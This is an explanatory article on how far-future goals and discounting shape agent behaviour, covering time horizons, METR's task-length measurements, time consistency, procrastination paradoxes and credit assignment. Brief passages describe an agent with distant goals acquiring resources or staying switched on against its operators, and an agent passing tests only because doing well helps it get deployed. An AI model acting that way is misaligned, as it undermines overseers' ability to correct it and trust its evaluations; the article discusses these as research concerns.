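# Far-future goals and long-horizon agents: how distant objectives shape present behaviour

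## What it means for a goal to reach into the future

A far-future goal concerns outcomes long after the agent acts. People have such goals when they save for retirement or plant an orchard. An artificial agent could have one because its designers specified it or because training happened to produce it. Economists have long studied how people weigh sooner against later. Researchers have described the same trade-off mathematically in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from scores on its own behaviour. AI safety researchers are also interested because an agent with a distant goal has reason to do things that bring no immediate benefit. Some of these, such as gathering money or staying switched on, could bring it into conflict with the people who run it.

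*Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (Majeed, 2021) describes a squirrel as choosing between eating its nuts now and saving them for the winter. Storing a nut provides no food at the time. It is an *instrumental step*, an action that an agent values only for what it makes possible later.

### The basic vocabulary

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) uses *agent* in a loose sense, for something that pursues objectives guided by a model of the world. Its example is a traveller who wants to be in New York and therefore buys a flight, checks when it leaves and gets up early to pack. An agent's *policy* is the rule by which it picks an action in each situation. In a neural network, the policy is whatever the network computes between input and action, even if nobody wrote that rule down.

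In reinforcement learning, trainers give the agent a score at each step, called the *reward*. The *return* is the sum of rewards over time, usually with less weight on later ones. An agent that always takes the action with the highest expected return may store a nut that an agent maximizing immediate reward would eat. Trainers also divide activity into *episodes*, stretches they treat as one unit, such as a game or a conversation.

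A trained agent's goal may differ from the reward used to train it. An agent "cares about" week 300, in the sense used here, if a change in what it expects to happen in week 300 can change what it does now. This doesn't require the agent to have an inner life.

### One shop, two instructions

Suppose a program runs a small shop. It sets prices, orders stock, schedules staff and pays the bills. The owner tells it to maximise profit, which here means money in minus money out. She might ask for the highest profit this week or the highest total over ten years, with all 520 weeks counting equally.

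The program makes many of the same decisions under either instruction, such as buying from the cheaper of two wholesalers and locking the door at night. Its decisions differ when the losses and gains from a choice fall in different weeks.

A training course for the two assistants, for example, costs the shop $800 in fees and lost hours in the week it takes place, then adds $20 to every later week's profit. It pays for itself after forty weeks and leaves the shop $9,580 better off over the ten years.

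The shop also owes $5,000, due at the end of year ten, and pays 8% interest on it once a year. Clearing the debt today takes $5,000 out of this week's figure but saves $4,000 in interest over the ten years, as well as the $5,000 repayment. A program that counted only nine years would leave the loan alone, because it would count $3,600 in saved interest but not the repayment in year ten. Making a goal slightly longer can therefore reverse a decision.

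Reputation is a smaller-scale example. Suppose a customer brings a faulty kettle back to a shop a day after the guarantee ran out, and a free replacement costs the shop $30. If replacing the kettle keeps a customer who brings in $2 of profit a week, the shop recovers the $30 in fifteen weeks and is about $1,000 ahead after ten years.

The one-week program turns down all three, but it need not have misjudged anything. It could forecast the later gains perfectly and still refuse, because they don't count toward its total. It would skip the boiler's annual service for the same reason. Each program follows its own instruction well, so these refusals don't show that the ten-year program is more intelligent. Majeed notes that there is no universal way to compare the decisions of individuals who value future outcomes differently.

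### Five quantities that share a name

"Time horizon" can refer to at least five things, and arguments about AI often slide from one to another.

An agent's *goal horizon* is how far into the future it cares about outcomes. In the shop example, the horizon is one week or ten years.

*Discounting* is how fast an outcome loses weight with delay. A discount factor is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward's weight for each step of delay. With a weekly factor of 0.9, the staff course is not worth its $800 cost even under the ten-year instruction, because the later gains total about $180 after discounting.

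*Planning depth* is how many steps ahead the agent reasons. A program with a ten-year goal might plan only a few days ahead and rely on a rule such as "keep regular customers happy".

*Episode length* describes the training set-up. For example, trainers might run a simulated shop for a year and then reset it. Whether the trained program's goals are also limited to that year depends on which consequences the training updates respond to, as discussed below.

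The *length of task* that a system can complete is a measure of its ability. The best-known version comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures a task's difficulty by how long a human expert needs to complete it.

Inconsistent terminology adds to the confusion. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) reserves "time horizon" for the future moment at which an agent assesses outcomes. It uses "temporal scope" for the interval the agent weighs, and "temporal preference" for how much timing changes an outcome's value. METR uses "time horizon" to mean something different from all three.

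Any two of the five can come apart:

| Pair | A case where they differ |
|---|---|
| Goal horizon and discounting | Over the same ten years, equal weights make the staff course worthwhile and a weekly factor of 0.9 does not. |
| Goal horizon and planning depth | A chess program searches many moves ahead and cares about nothing after the game. A person can care about the next century and plan one day ahead. |
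| Goal horizon and episode length | A simulated shop runs for ten years per episode, but the program aims only at each current week's profit. |
| Goal horizon and task length | A coding agent finishes a day-long job and is indifferent to what happens once the tests pass. |
| Discounting and planning depth | A chess program values a win on move 80 as highly as one on move 20, yet searches ten moves ahead and estimates the rest. |
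| Discounting and episode length | A heating controller runs for years without a reset, with weights that fade within an hour. |
| Discounting and task length | A program gives full weight to profit in year ten and cannot manage a stocktake. |
| Planning depth and episode length | A network plays a whole game of chess by picking each move at a glance, without search. |
| Planning depth and task length | An agent gets through a day of debugging one fix at a time. |
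| Episode length and task length | A thousand one-hour maths problems in one session make a long episode, but METR would count a one-hour task done a thousand times. |

Shallow planning is weak evidence that an agent's goals are short-term. A chess program that searches only ten moves ahead can still play for a win on move 80, because its estimate of a position substitutes for examining the later moves. Similarly, squirrels presumably store food for winter without reasoning about the months ahead.

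### What METR measures

METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt its tasks. For most tasks, the human time is the geometric mean of how long the successful attempts took. METR then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The agent's 50% time horizon is the human time at which that predicted chance is 50%. METR also reports an 80% horizon.

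METR estimated GPT-5's 50% time horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes, but its success rate varied widely between tasks of similar length. On tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

The original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), gave OpenAI's o3 model a 50% horizon of around 110 minutes and found that the frontier had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. A press report citing The Information, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), gives the main figures in rounded form. According to the report, recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take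 a person about a work week, and this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

Estimates of how fast AI time horizons are growing are more reliable than any single model's score. METR warned in May 2026 that values above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing task suite. Its new suite adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Before that, METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had an interval from 5 to 66 hours, as Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variant, but a systematic error as large as the spread between individual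 people would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Increasing the horizon by the same factor can also be harder at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI systems, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

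METR cautions that its time horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long an agent can work alone; agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. The people used for comparison have little context, like a new hire or a freelancer, and an experienced employee would often be quicker. The tasks are mainly in software, machine learning and security, with clear criteria for success, and METR expects horizons in other kinds of work to differ by orders of magnitude. The original paper also lists ways its tasks differ from real work: they are scored automatically, involve no other agents and place few limits on resources. Witkin draws on this list in *Against the METR graph* and concludes that the benchmark reveals almost nothing of substance. That seems too strong, since the trend survives reanalysis. But the differences do mean that a work-week horizon doesn't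 show that a program could run a shop for a week, because a shop has staff, suppliers and limited cash.

Data from real work point the same way. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on those that would take four to eight. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, takes such figures as proof that the benchmark badly misrepresents current ability. One would also expect them from METR's caveats, since real tasks are messier and depend more on context. The November update itself found models weak on judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, although newer models came closer than those of a year ago.

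An agent's time horizon doesn't show what it wants, because in METR's tests the experimenters supply the objective and the score depends only on whether the agent meets it. Two equally skilled agents would have identical time horizons even if one cared only about passing the present test and the other had a ten-year aim and passed because good results help it get deployed. A long horizon does indicate capacity. An agent that can finish a week's work could also complete a week-long step towards a distant goal, if it had one.

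### Outcomes, conduct and deadlines

An *outcome goal* ranks courses of action only by the states of the world they lead to. Ten-year profit is an example. If honest bargaining and a lie to the wholesaler would leave the shop in exactly the same position, the profit goal ranks them equally. "Do not lie" is a preference about conduct, so it still ranks honest bargaining above the lie.

Every rule of conduct can be redescribed as a goal about outcomes by treating facts such as "the program lied on Tuesday" as part of the state of the world, but this hides a difference in behaviour. Suppose that one lie today would stop the shop's assistants from telling five lies tomorrow. A program with the goal "as few lies as possible in this shop" tells the lie, while a program with the rule "do not lie" refuses, because the rule governs its own present act and doesn't give it an outcome to bring about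 by whatever means work.

A deadline in a goal is different from a rule about stopping, though the two are easy to confuse. If the owner says "maximise the profit you have made by six on Saturday", the program still has an outcome goal, but only outcomes up to that time count. As Rios-Sialer and colleagues put it, choosing an action that cannot take effect by the deadline would be incoherent, so the program has no reason to train staff on Saturday afternoon or to protect Monday's profit. At five to six it would take an advance payment for goods that the shop cannot deliver.

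The rule "stop work at six" limits a program's conduct, however much profit remains to be made. Adding the rule to a ten-year profit goal doesn't change how far into the future the goal extends. The program can stop at six and still pursue later profit by spending the afternoon setting up automatic orders for the evening.

Real instructions are usually mixtures. Take "maximise ten-year profit without breaking a promise". The shop has promised to pay a supplier $2,000 on Friday, and on Thursday a closing competitor offers stock for $2,000 in cash that would add $3,000 to ten-year profit, even after the supplier's annoyance. The shop can afford only one of the two. What the program does depends on how the promise enters its goal:

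- As a fixed rule, the promise removes the purchase from the list of options, and the program pays the supplier.
- As a price, say a $1,000 penalty for each breach, it makes the purchase less attractive. The program buys the stock and comes out $2,000 ahead.
- As an outcome goal, "as few broken promises as possible over ten years", it usually favours paying. But if the profit from the stock would let the shop meet three later payments that it would otherwise miss, the program breaks one promise to keep three.

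Only the fixed rule is a preference about conduct, and even under that rule, the profit goal still shapes every choice the rule permits. The program therefore has reason to make fewer promises, word them loosely, and persuade the supplier to release it from them.

Promises also make it harder to say that a conduct rule concerns only the present act. The program could promise the same $2,000 to two suppliers without breaking any promise today, then be unable to keep both promises on Friday. To prevent that, the rule has to forbid promises that the program expects to break. The program then has to look ahead to the payment date to follow the rule, though the rule still gives it no distant result to pursue.

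## How agents weigh later rewards against sooner ones

The ten-year shop program counted all 520 weeks equally, but most reinforcement learning uses a discount factor, written γ. If r₀ is the reward at the present step, r₁ the reward at the next step and so on, the agent tries to maximise the *discounted return*:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Under exponential, or geometric, discounting with γ = 0.5, each reward counts half as much as the one before, so three rewards of 8 in a row are worth 8 + 4 + 2 = 14. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, trace discounted utility to the economist Paul Samuelson's 1937 work and note that economists and computer scientists still use it widely.

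### The effective horizon

Under this rule a reward never loses all its weight, unless γ is 0 and the agent attends only to the present step. But the weights shrink fast enough to have a finite sum:

1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + … = 1/(1−γ)

An agent with discount factor γ has an *effective horizon* of 1/(1−γ) steps, which is the sum of the weights it gives to rewards at every step. If the agent expects a reward of 1 at every step forever, its discounted return is the same as if it counted each reward in full for 1/(1−γ) steps and ignored the rest. With γ = 0.99, the effective horizon is 100 steps. Rewards fade gradually and are not cut off at that point, so a reward 100 steps away still keeps about 37% of its weight.

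Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, uses the same name for a slightly different quantity, the number of steps that contain half of the total weight. The two grow together:

| γ | 1/(1−γ) | Steps that contain half the weight | Weight of a reward 100 steps away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | about 7 | 0.003% |
| 0.95 | 20 | about 14 | 0.6% |
| 0.99 | 100 | about 69 | 37% |
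| 0.999 | 1,000 | about 693 | 90% |

The effective horizon for a given γ depends on how long a step lasts. A factor of 0.99 per week gives an effective horizon of almost two years, but the same factor per day gives just over three months. The shop's $800 staff course breaks even at a weekly factor of about 0.976. Discounting future money at 8% a year, the interest rate on the shop's loan, is equivalent to a weekly factor of about 0.9985, with an effective horizon of 13 years.

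Hutter objects that any fixed discount factor γ builds in a time scale, and that some task will always need a longer one. He notes that a horizon of five steps is enough for tic-tac-toe but far too short for chess. A fixed γ can also stop an agent from learning. Suppose an agent must choose between two slot machines with unknown payouts. Trying the less familiar machine means giving up some expected reward now, and helps only by improving later choices. For any γ below 1, an agent following the best discounted policy can therefore settle on the worse machine and never learn that the other is better.

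### The same rewards, opposite behaviour

Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017), in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation*, built a small environment to isolate the effect of discounting. At every step, the agent can either take a small reward and return to the start of a chain, or move one link along the chain. Moving along earns little or nothing until the agent reaches the end, where it receives a large reward and the chain begins again.

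Suppose the small reward is 1 and the chain has ten links, with a reward of 20 at the end. Over ten steps, the impatient policy collects 10 and the patient policy collects 20, before discounting. With discounting, the ten small rewards are worth 1 + γ + … + γ⁹ = (1−γ¹⁰)/(1−γ). The large reward comes nine steps after the first small one, so it is worth 20γ⁹. Both policies repeat every ten steps, so the one with the higher discounted total over one round also has the higher total overall.

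| γ | Ten small rewards | One large reward | Preferred policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4.46 | 2.68 | impatient |
| 0.87 | 5.78 | 5.71 | impatient |
| 0.88 | 6.01 | 6.33 | patient |
| 0.95 | 8.03 | 12.60 | patient |

The preference switches at γ ≈ 0.872, where the effective horizon is a little under eight steps. Raising γ from 0.87 to 0.88 is enough to change an agent from always taking the small reward to never taking it. Someone who knew every reward in the environment but not γ could not predict which the agent would do.

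The agent's choice also depends on its position. With γ = 0.8, it would not set out along the chain, but it would finish if it started halfway. Five moves from the end, the large reward is worth 20 × 0.8⁴ ≈ 8.2, while taking the small reward at every step forever is worth 5.

Lamont and colleagues ran a version with six links, a small reward of 4 and a large reward of 1,000. They gave the agent full knowledge of the environment so that mistaken beliefs could not affect the result. Agents with γ of 0.4 or less followed the impatient policy and earned 792 over 200 steps. Agents with γ of 0.6 or more earned 33,000. At 0.5 the agent wavered between the two policies. The researchers think this was probably because its planning algorithm only samples possible futures and makes errors when the options are close in value.

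### Deadlines, moving windows and averages

Exponential discounting and a fixed deadline, like the shop's ten years, are two of several ways to keep a sum of rewards from growing without limit. An agent with a deadline plans over a shorter period as the date approaches. With thirty weeks left, the program would no longer pay for the staff course, which needs forty weeks to recover its cost.

An agent with a deadline has to track how much time remains, while an agent with an infinite horizon doesn't, because its future is equally long on every date. The textbook *Dynamic Programming* (2024) explains that one calculation of how good each situation is will therefore work for every date. An infinite horizon is a reasonable approximation when decisions are frequent and there is no clear end date, and the same book points out that using one doesn't commit anyone to the view that people live forever.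 Deadlines also require the designer to know the agent's lifetime in advance, but Hutter observes that how long people let a system run often depends on how well it performs.

A *moving window* gives full weight to the next few steps and none to anything later, and it moves forward with the agent. Chess programs that search to a fixed depth work roughly like this. Lattimore and Hutter give an example in which this method fails. Suppose an agent can claim a prize once, and the prize is worth 1/2 at step 1, 2/3 at step 2, 3/4 at step 3 and so on. The agent considers only the present step and the next. At step 1 it plans to wait and claim 2/3 at step 2, but at step 2 it sees 3/4 ahead and waits again. It keeps waiting forever and gets nothing. An exponential agent with γ = 0.99 claims the prize at step 9 or step 10, which are equally good because 9/10 equals 0.99 × 10/11. Lattimore and Hutter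 add that failures this serious seem rare in game-playing programs, presumably because few games arrange their rewards this way.

Another approach is to maximise the *average reward* per step over an unlimited future, which doesn't require choosing γ. In the ten-link chain, the patient policy is better by this measure because it averages 2 and the impatient policy averages 1. But temporary gains and losses don't affect a long-run average. A shop that loses money for fifty years and then earns $1,000 a week forever has the same long-run average as one that earns $1,000 a week from the start.

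The average reward may also never settle to a limit. Hutter gives a sequence in which runs of ones and zeros alternate and each run is twice as long as the one before, so the average keeps swinging between about 1/3 and 2/3. He also proves that if the average reward and the discounted value of the future (rescaled so that the weights add up to 1) both have limits, those limits are equal, so the choice between them matters less in the very long run.

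Hutter is also interested in giving the reward at step k of the agent's life a weight of about 1/k². The agent then becomes more far-sighted with age, because at step k about half of the remaining weight lies in the next k steps. He remarks that people may be similar, since someone of age k rarely plans more than k years ahead. The agent doesn't abandon its plans as it becomes more far-sighted, because the weight of each step's reward is fixed from the start. However, according to *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, an agent can perform very poorly if it counts rewards only up to a cut-off date and keeps moving that date further out, for instance to the square of its current age.

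### Whether the agent keeps to its plan

An agent is *time-consistent* if it still prefers its earlier plan when the time comes to carry it out. Lattimore and Hutter prove that this requires the relative weight of rewards at any two future dates to stay the same as the dates approach. If the agent gives rewards in week 40 twice as much weight as rewards in week 50 today, it must still do so in week 39.

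A fixed deadline and the 1/k² scheme both pass this test because they weight rewards by date. Most discounting schemes weight them by delay instead. Lattimore and Hutter report that the economist Robert Strotz showed in 1955 that exponential discounting is the only time-consistent scheme of this kind. Two rewards that are one and two steps away today will be zero and one step away tomorrow, so their relative weight stays the same only if each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by the same factor, γ.

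*Hyperbolic* discounting breaks this rule. In its simplest form, a reward of size A after a delay of D days is worth A/(1+D). The first day of delay halves a reward's value, but going from a delay of 30 days to one of 31 reduces it by only 3%. Consider an agent that can have 10 on one day or 15 on the day after:

- If the first reward is available today, 10 today is worth 10 and 15 tomorrow is worth 7.5, so the agent takes the 10.
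- If both are a month away, 10 in 30 days is worth 10/31 ≈ 0.32 and 15 in 31 days is worth 15/32 ≈ 0.47, so the agent prefers the 15.

The agent therefore plans to wait for the 15, but the two options tie when the smaller reward is one day away, and after that it prefers the smaller one. An exponential agent that prefers the 15 in advance will still prefer it on the day the smaller reward is available. According to Lattimore and Hutter, many people show the hyperbolic pattern. They would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30, but thirty days later they take the $100.

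Hyperbolic discounting can also make an agent put things off. Suppose each step of the ten-link chain takes a day, the agent can complete the chain only once, and the final reward is raised to 30. Over the next eleven days, starting today is worth about 3.09, which is 30/10 for the large reward plus 1/11 for a small reward on the last day. Never starting, and taking the small reward every day, is worth 3.02. But taking the small reward today and starting tomorrow is worth 1 + 30/11, or 3.73. The agent prefers starting today to never starting, but it would rather start tomorrow, and tomorrow it will make the same comparison.

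An agent that discounts exponentially cannot keep putting off a chain that is worth doing. Suppose each step of waiting earns a reward of 1 and starting the chain now is worth V. Waiting one step and then starting is worth 1 + γV, where γ is the discount factor. This is greater than V only when V is less than 1/(1−γ), the value of never starting, so the agent prefers to wait only if the chain is not worth doing at all.

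Lamont and colleagues report a simulated hyperbolic agent that procrastinated in this way. At each of 200 steps it planned to take the small reward once more and then set off along the chain, but it never did. This run is weaker evidence than it looks, because under the formula they print, the agent should have gone straight for the large reward. The reward of 1,000 would be worth more than 50 at the start of the chain in every hyperbolic run, while six small rewards of 4 total 24 even without discounting. Either the simulator used a different formula or its search valued the options incorrectly. The argument that hyperbolic agents can procrastinate can be checked by hand, so it doesn't depend on this run.

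### Why an agent might bind itself

An agent that can predict its own change of mind has reason to prevent it. The hyperbolic agent knows on day 0 that it will take the 10 on day 30, although it would now prefer to wait for the 15. It would therefore accept a contract that pays only 11 on day 31 if the contract also removed the option of taking the 10, because on day 0 it values the 11 at 0.34 and the 10 at 0.32. People do something similar when they put savings in an account that charges them for withdrawing early.

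If no such contract is available, the agent can at least take its later behaviour into account. Lattimore and Hutter treat the agent at each step as a separate player in a game, with its own weights. In one example the agent can take 4 now and nothing afterwards. Otherwise it gets 1 now, and at step 2 it chooses between 3 at once and 1 followed by 3 at step 3. At step 1 its weights for the three steps are 2, 1 and 2, so the options look like this:

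- Taking 4 now is worth 8.
- Taking 1 and then 3 is worth 5.
- Taking 1, then 1, then 3 is worth 9.

The last option looks best at first. But at step 2 the agent will give that step a weight of 3 and step 3 a weight of 1. Taking the 3 immediately will then be worth 9 and waiting will be worth 6, so the agent will take the 3. An agent that foresees this should take the 4, unless it can commit itself to the longest path for a small enough fee.

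Foresight also helps the agent with the two-step window. Suppose it expects that it would claim the prize only at even-numbered steps. Then at step 2 it gains nothing within its window by waiting, because it wouldn't claim the prize at step 3, so it takes 2/3 immediately. But it could just as consistently expect to claim the prize only at odd-numbered steps, in which case it takes 1/2 at step 1. Lattimore and Hutter prove that at least one such self-consistent plan always exists in their setting. Because there may be several, they see another reason to use time-consistent discounting.

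An agent loses little if the weights it gives to future rewards shift only slightly over time. Lattimore and Hutter show that its loss, judged by its original weights, can't be much larger than the total shift. Rounding errors in the discount factor γ therefore do little harm, and the same is true of cutting off an exponentially discounting agent's calculations at a sufficiently distant step.

### Goals with no end date

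Keeping to a plan doesn't guarantee that the agent ever acts. In 1983 the philosopher John Pollock imagined a bottle of EverBetter Wine, which improves every day without end. Suppose its owner is immortal and has only one bottle. Whichever day she picks to drink it, the next would be better. If she waits whenever waiting is better, she never drinks the wine, which is the worst possible result. The agent with the moving window got nothing because it kept abandoning its plans. The owner's preferences never change, but she also gets nothing because there is no best day to choose.

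An agent can put off acting forever even when the reward for waiting doesn't grow without limit, as Hutter shows with an example he sums up as "immortal agents are lazy". His agent gets a single reward of (k−1)/k, where k is the step at which it first takes a certain action. If its lifetime is m steps, it should act at step m. The longer its lifetime, the later it should act, and an agent that maximises over an infinite lifetime never acts. Acting at step 100 would have earned it 0.99, and waiting longer could have added less than 0.01.

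*Satan, Saint Peter and saint Petersburg* calls the general pattern "discontinuity at infinity". Each choice in an endless sequence looks sound, and the value of the choices approaches a high level, but the policy they converge on is worth much less. Chance can produce the same pattern, as in a coin game from *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020). A player with $2 can quit or flip. Heads multiplies the winnings by some number above 2, and tails wipes them out and adds a small penalty that grows each turn. If heads triples the money, the first flip raises the expected total from $2 to $2.50, and every later flip is favourable too. A player who maximises expected money therefore keeps flipping until the coin comes up tails, which is certain to happen eventually.

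An agent can also delay forever when waiting brings no benefit. Eliezer Yudkowsky posed this problem, called the *procrastination paradox*, and Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares developed it. An agent has to make sure that somebody presses a button at some point, and any day will do. Each day it can press the button or leave the job to its successor, which may be the same agent a day later. It makes a choice only when it can prove that the choice will achieve the goal. If the agent reasons that its successor will also act only on such a proof, and that whatever the successor proves is true, it concludes that it can leave the button alone. Every later agent reasons the same way, so nobody presses the button even though each agent has proved that somebody will.

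A better reason for trusting the successor might fix this, but it is surprisingly hard to provide. Martin Löb's theorem implies that a consistent formal system that can express arithmetic can't prove that everything it proves is true. According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), agents that trust their future selves because they trust their own reasoning are inconsistent, while those that do so without a reason tend to be consistent, but they put tasks off forever.

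*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) explains why delegating is harder than taking a single action. An agent that delegates has to vouch in advance for every conclusion its successor might reach, not just justify one action. The paper cites two constructions in which each agent in an infinite line can prove that it is justified in activating the next, and the agents' powers of proof never fall below a set level. *Embedded Agency* notes that the results in this area cover only limited kinds of agent, such as those that aim to meet a threshold of acceptability.

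### What ends the delay

Exponential discounting determines when the wine's owner should drink it. Suppose the wine is worth t on day t, and γ = 0.99 per day. From day 0, drinking it on day t is worth t × 0.99ᵗ. Waiting one more day multiplies the wine's value by (t+1)/t and its weight by 0.99. The two effects cancel when t is 99, since 0.99 × 100 = 99, so days 99 and 100 are equally good. Before day 99 she should wait, and after day 100 any further delay lowers the discounted value.

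Other ways of weighing time give very different answers for the same bottle:

| Rule | When the owner drinks |
|---|---|
| Equal weight forever | Never |
| Equal weight up to day 500 | Day 500 |
| Exponential, γ = 0.99 | Day 99 or 100 |
| Exponential, γ = 0.999 | Day 999 or 1,000 |
| Window of today and tomorrow | Never |
| Hyperbolic, 1/(1+D) | By day 2 |
| Long-run average | No preference, since one bottle adds nothing to an infinite average |

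Under hyperbolic discounting, the owner plans on day 0 to wait as long as possible, because she values drinking on day t at t/(1+t), which keeps rising. On day 2, however, the wine is worth 2 to her if she drinks it that day and only 3/2 if she waits until day 3, so she drinks it then and gets almost the worst wine on offer.

Exponential discounting works here because the wine improves by a constant amount. If it improved by 2% a day, an owner with γ = 0.99 would still wait forever, because each day of delay would multiply the discounted value by 1.02 × 0.99, or about 1.01. The player in the coin game would keep flipping too. Lattimore and Hutter exclude such cases by assuming that every reward lies between 0 and 1, which ensures that an agent with exponential discounting always has a best policy. Raising γ towards 1 only makes the wine's owner wait longer, so it doesn't lead to a sensible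 policy for the undiscounted problem. Hutter warns that the policy an agent approaches this way can perform very poorly.

Discounting leads an agent that maximises reward to press the button today, because pressing it today counts for 1 and pressing it tomorrow counts for γ, which is less than 1. Discounting makes no difference to an agent that checks only whether somebody will press the button at some point. A deadline helps more with that kind of agent, since the last agent in the line has no successor to rely on to press the button.

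Another remedy is to stop looking for the best option. The owner could decide in advance to drink the wine as soon as it is worth 50. Any such standard is arbitrary, but every one of them beats never drinking. Pollock himself later rejected the search for optimal plans, for a somewhat different reason. His *Against Optimality* describes an office robot that must deliver a document to either of two offices, the first of which is easier to reach. Going to the second office and then recharging the battery is a better plan than just going to the first. Going to the first and then recharging is better still, and adding more useful errands keeps improving the plan. He concludes that a robot in the real world shouldn't reject a plan merely because a better one exists, since one almost always does. The robot's problem seems milder than the wine owner's. Its plans can always be improved because each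 leaves something out, so a plan that covered everything might still be the best, whereas even a complete plan for the wine would have a better alternative.

### Part of the goal, or a convenience?

The wine's owner has no obvious reason to care less about her enjoyment on day 200 than on day 100. If the discount factor γ only serves to make the sums finite, it seems a poor basis for deciding when to drink the wine.

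The chain example suggests that γ is nonetheless part of the goal. Two agents with identical rewards but slightly different discount factors pursue different outcomes for as long as they run, so a full description of either agent's goal must include its γ. Lattimore and Hutter also point out that an explicit discount lets whoever controls the agent adjust how short-sighted it is. For this reason, some researchers have considered making agents impatient as a safety measure.

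On the other view, γ represents facts about the world. Lattimore and Hutter note that an agent would discount exponentially if it had a chance of 1−γ of dying at each step and didn't care what happened afterwards. Suppose the owner values all days equally, but the bottle has a 1% chance of breaking each day. Her expected enjoyment from drinking on day t is again t × 0.99ᵗ, so she should drink on day 99 or 100 even though she has no preference for sooner over later. According to Lattimore and Hutter, Shane Legg and Hutter went further and argued that an agent needs no separate discount, because the description of the environment can include any risk from delay and any taste for early rewards.

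The need for finite sums has also become a weaker argument for discounting. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) shows how to give infinite totals precise values using the hyperreal numbers, which extend the ordinary numbers with infinitely large and infinitely small ones. One can then compare endless streams of benefits, such as 1 a day forever and 2 a day forever, without discounting either. This wouldn't help the owner of the wine, because the value of drinking it on any given day is already finite, and drinking it the next day is still better.

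Trainers choose the discount factor γ used to update a network, but the trained network may trade sooner rewards against later ones at a different rate. Researchers have therefore tried to infer discount rates from the choices that language models make.

The two readings of γ imply different behaviour when the risks change. Suppose someone offers the owner an unbreakable case for the bottle. If she discounts later days only because the bottle might break, she has reason to pay for the case, and once she has it she will wait well past day 100. If she cares less about later days and the bottle was never at risk, the case is worth nothing to her and she drinks the wine on the same day as before.

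## How agents find and learn steps that pay nothing now

The owner of the wine had only one choice, but most distant goals take a series of steps, and the early ones may earn nothing. Suppose the shop program can run a stall at a Christmas market. It has to apply for a permit one week, order stock the next, hire a stand the week after and then sell. Only selling earns money, a profit of $1,000. In any week the program can drop the plan and fill a one-off order worth $500 instead.

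The *Bellman equation*, which takes its name from the mathematician Richard Bellman, gives the value of each stage. It defines the value V of a situation s as the highest discounted return the agent can expect from there:

V(s) = max over actions a of [r(s, a) + γV(s′)]

Here r(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in situation s, and s′ is the situation that follows. If chance affects what follows, the agent averages V over the possibilities. With a weekly discount factor γ of 0.9, the values come from starting at the end and working backwards:

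| Next step in the plan | Carry on | Take the order | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell | $1,000 | $500 | $1,000 |
| Hire the stand | 0.9 × $1,000 = $900 | $500 | $900 |
| Order stock | 0.9 × $900 = $810 | $500 | $810 |
| Apply for the permit | 0.9 × $810 = $729 | $500 | $729 |

Applying for the permit earns nothing, but it is worth $729 because it leads to a later payment. With γ = 0.7, the program would give up when the time came to order stock, because carrying on would be worth $490 and it could take a $500 order instead. Applying for the permit would then lead only to that $500 a week later, which is worth $350 now, so the program would take the order immediately.

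The equation involves only the present step and the next situation. An agent with accurate values can therefore pursue a distant reward by planning only one step ahead, but accurate values are hard to get.

### Why the first success is rare

Working backwards requires knowing where each action leads. An agent that doesn't know this has to try actions to find out, and it learns nothing about a distant reward until it has reached that reward once.

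Suppose an agent must complete a chain of 20 steps, choosing between two actions at each. One action moves it forward, the other sends it back to the start, and it gets a reward only for finishing the chain. An agent that acts at random succeeds with probability (1/2)²⁰, or about once in a million attempts. Attempts last about two steps on average, so the agent needs about 2.1 million steps to finish once. Adding ten steps to the chain would multiply that by about a thousand. Researchers call a reward this rare *sparse*.

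Until the agent has seen the reward, being patient doesn't help, because γ = 0.999 gives it no more reason to move along the chain than γ = 0.5. Memory helps a great deal. An agent that recognises each link and never repeats an action that sent it back finishes within 230 steps, even if its first guess is wrong at every link. But this works only because each mistake sends the agent back immediately. If it learned only after all 20 choices whether every one was right, it might have to try all of the million or so combinations.

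### How credit travels back

After a success, the agent still has to work out which earlier actions deserve credit for it. This is the problem of *credit assignment*. One solution, *temporal-difference learning*, updates the value of each situation from the next one, using the error

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

A positive error means the step turned out better than the agent estimated, so the agent raises V(s). The first time it completes the 20-step chain, every estimate is still zero, so only the last step gains value. On the next success, step 19 gains some of that value. Value moves back one step with each success, so it takes 20 successes to reach the start.

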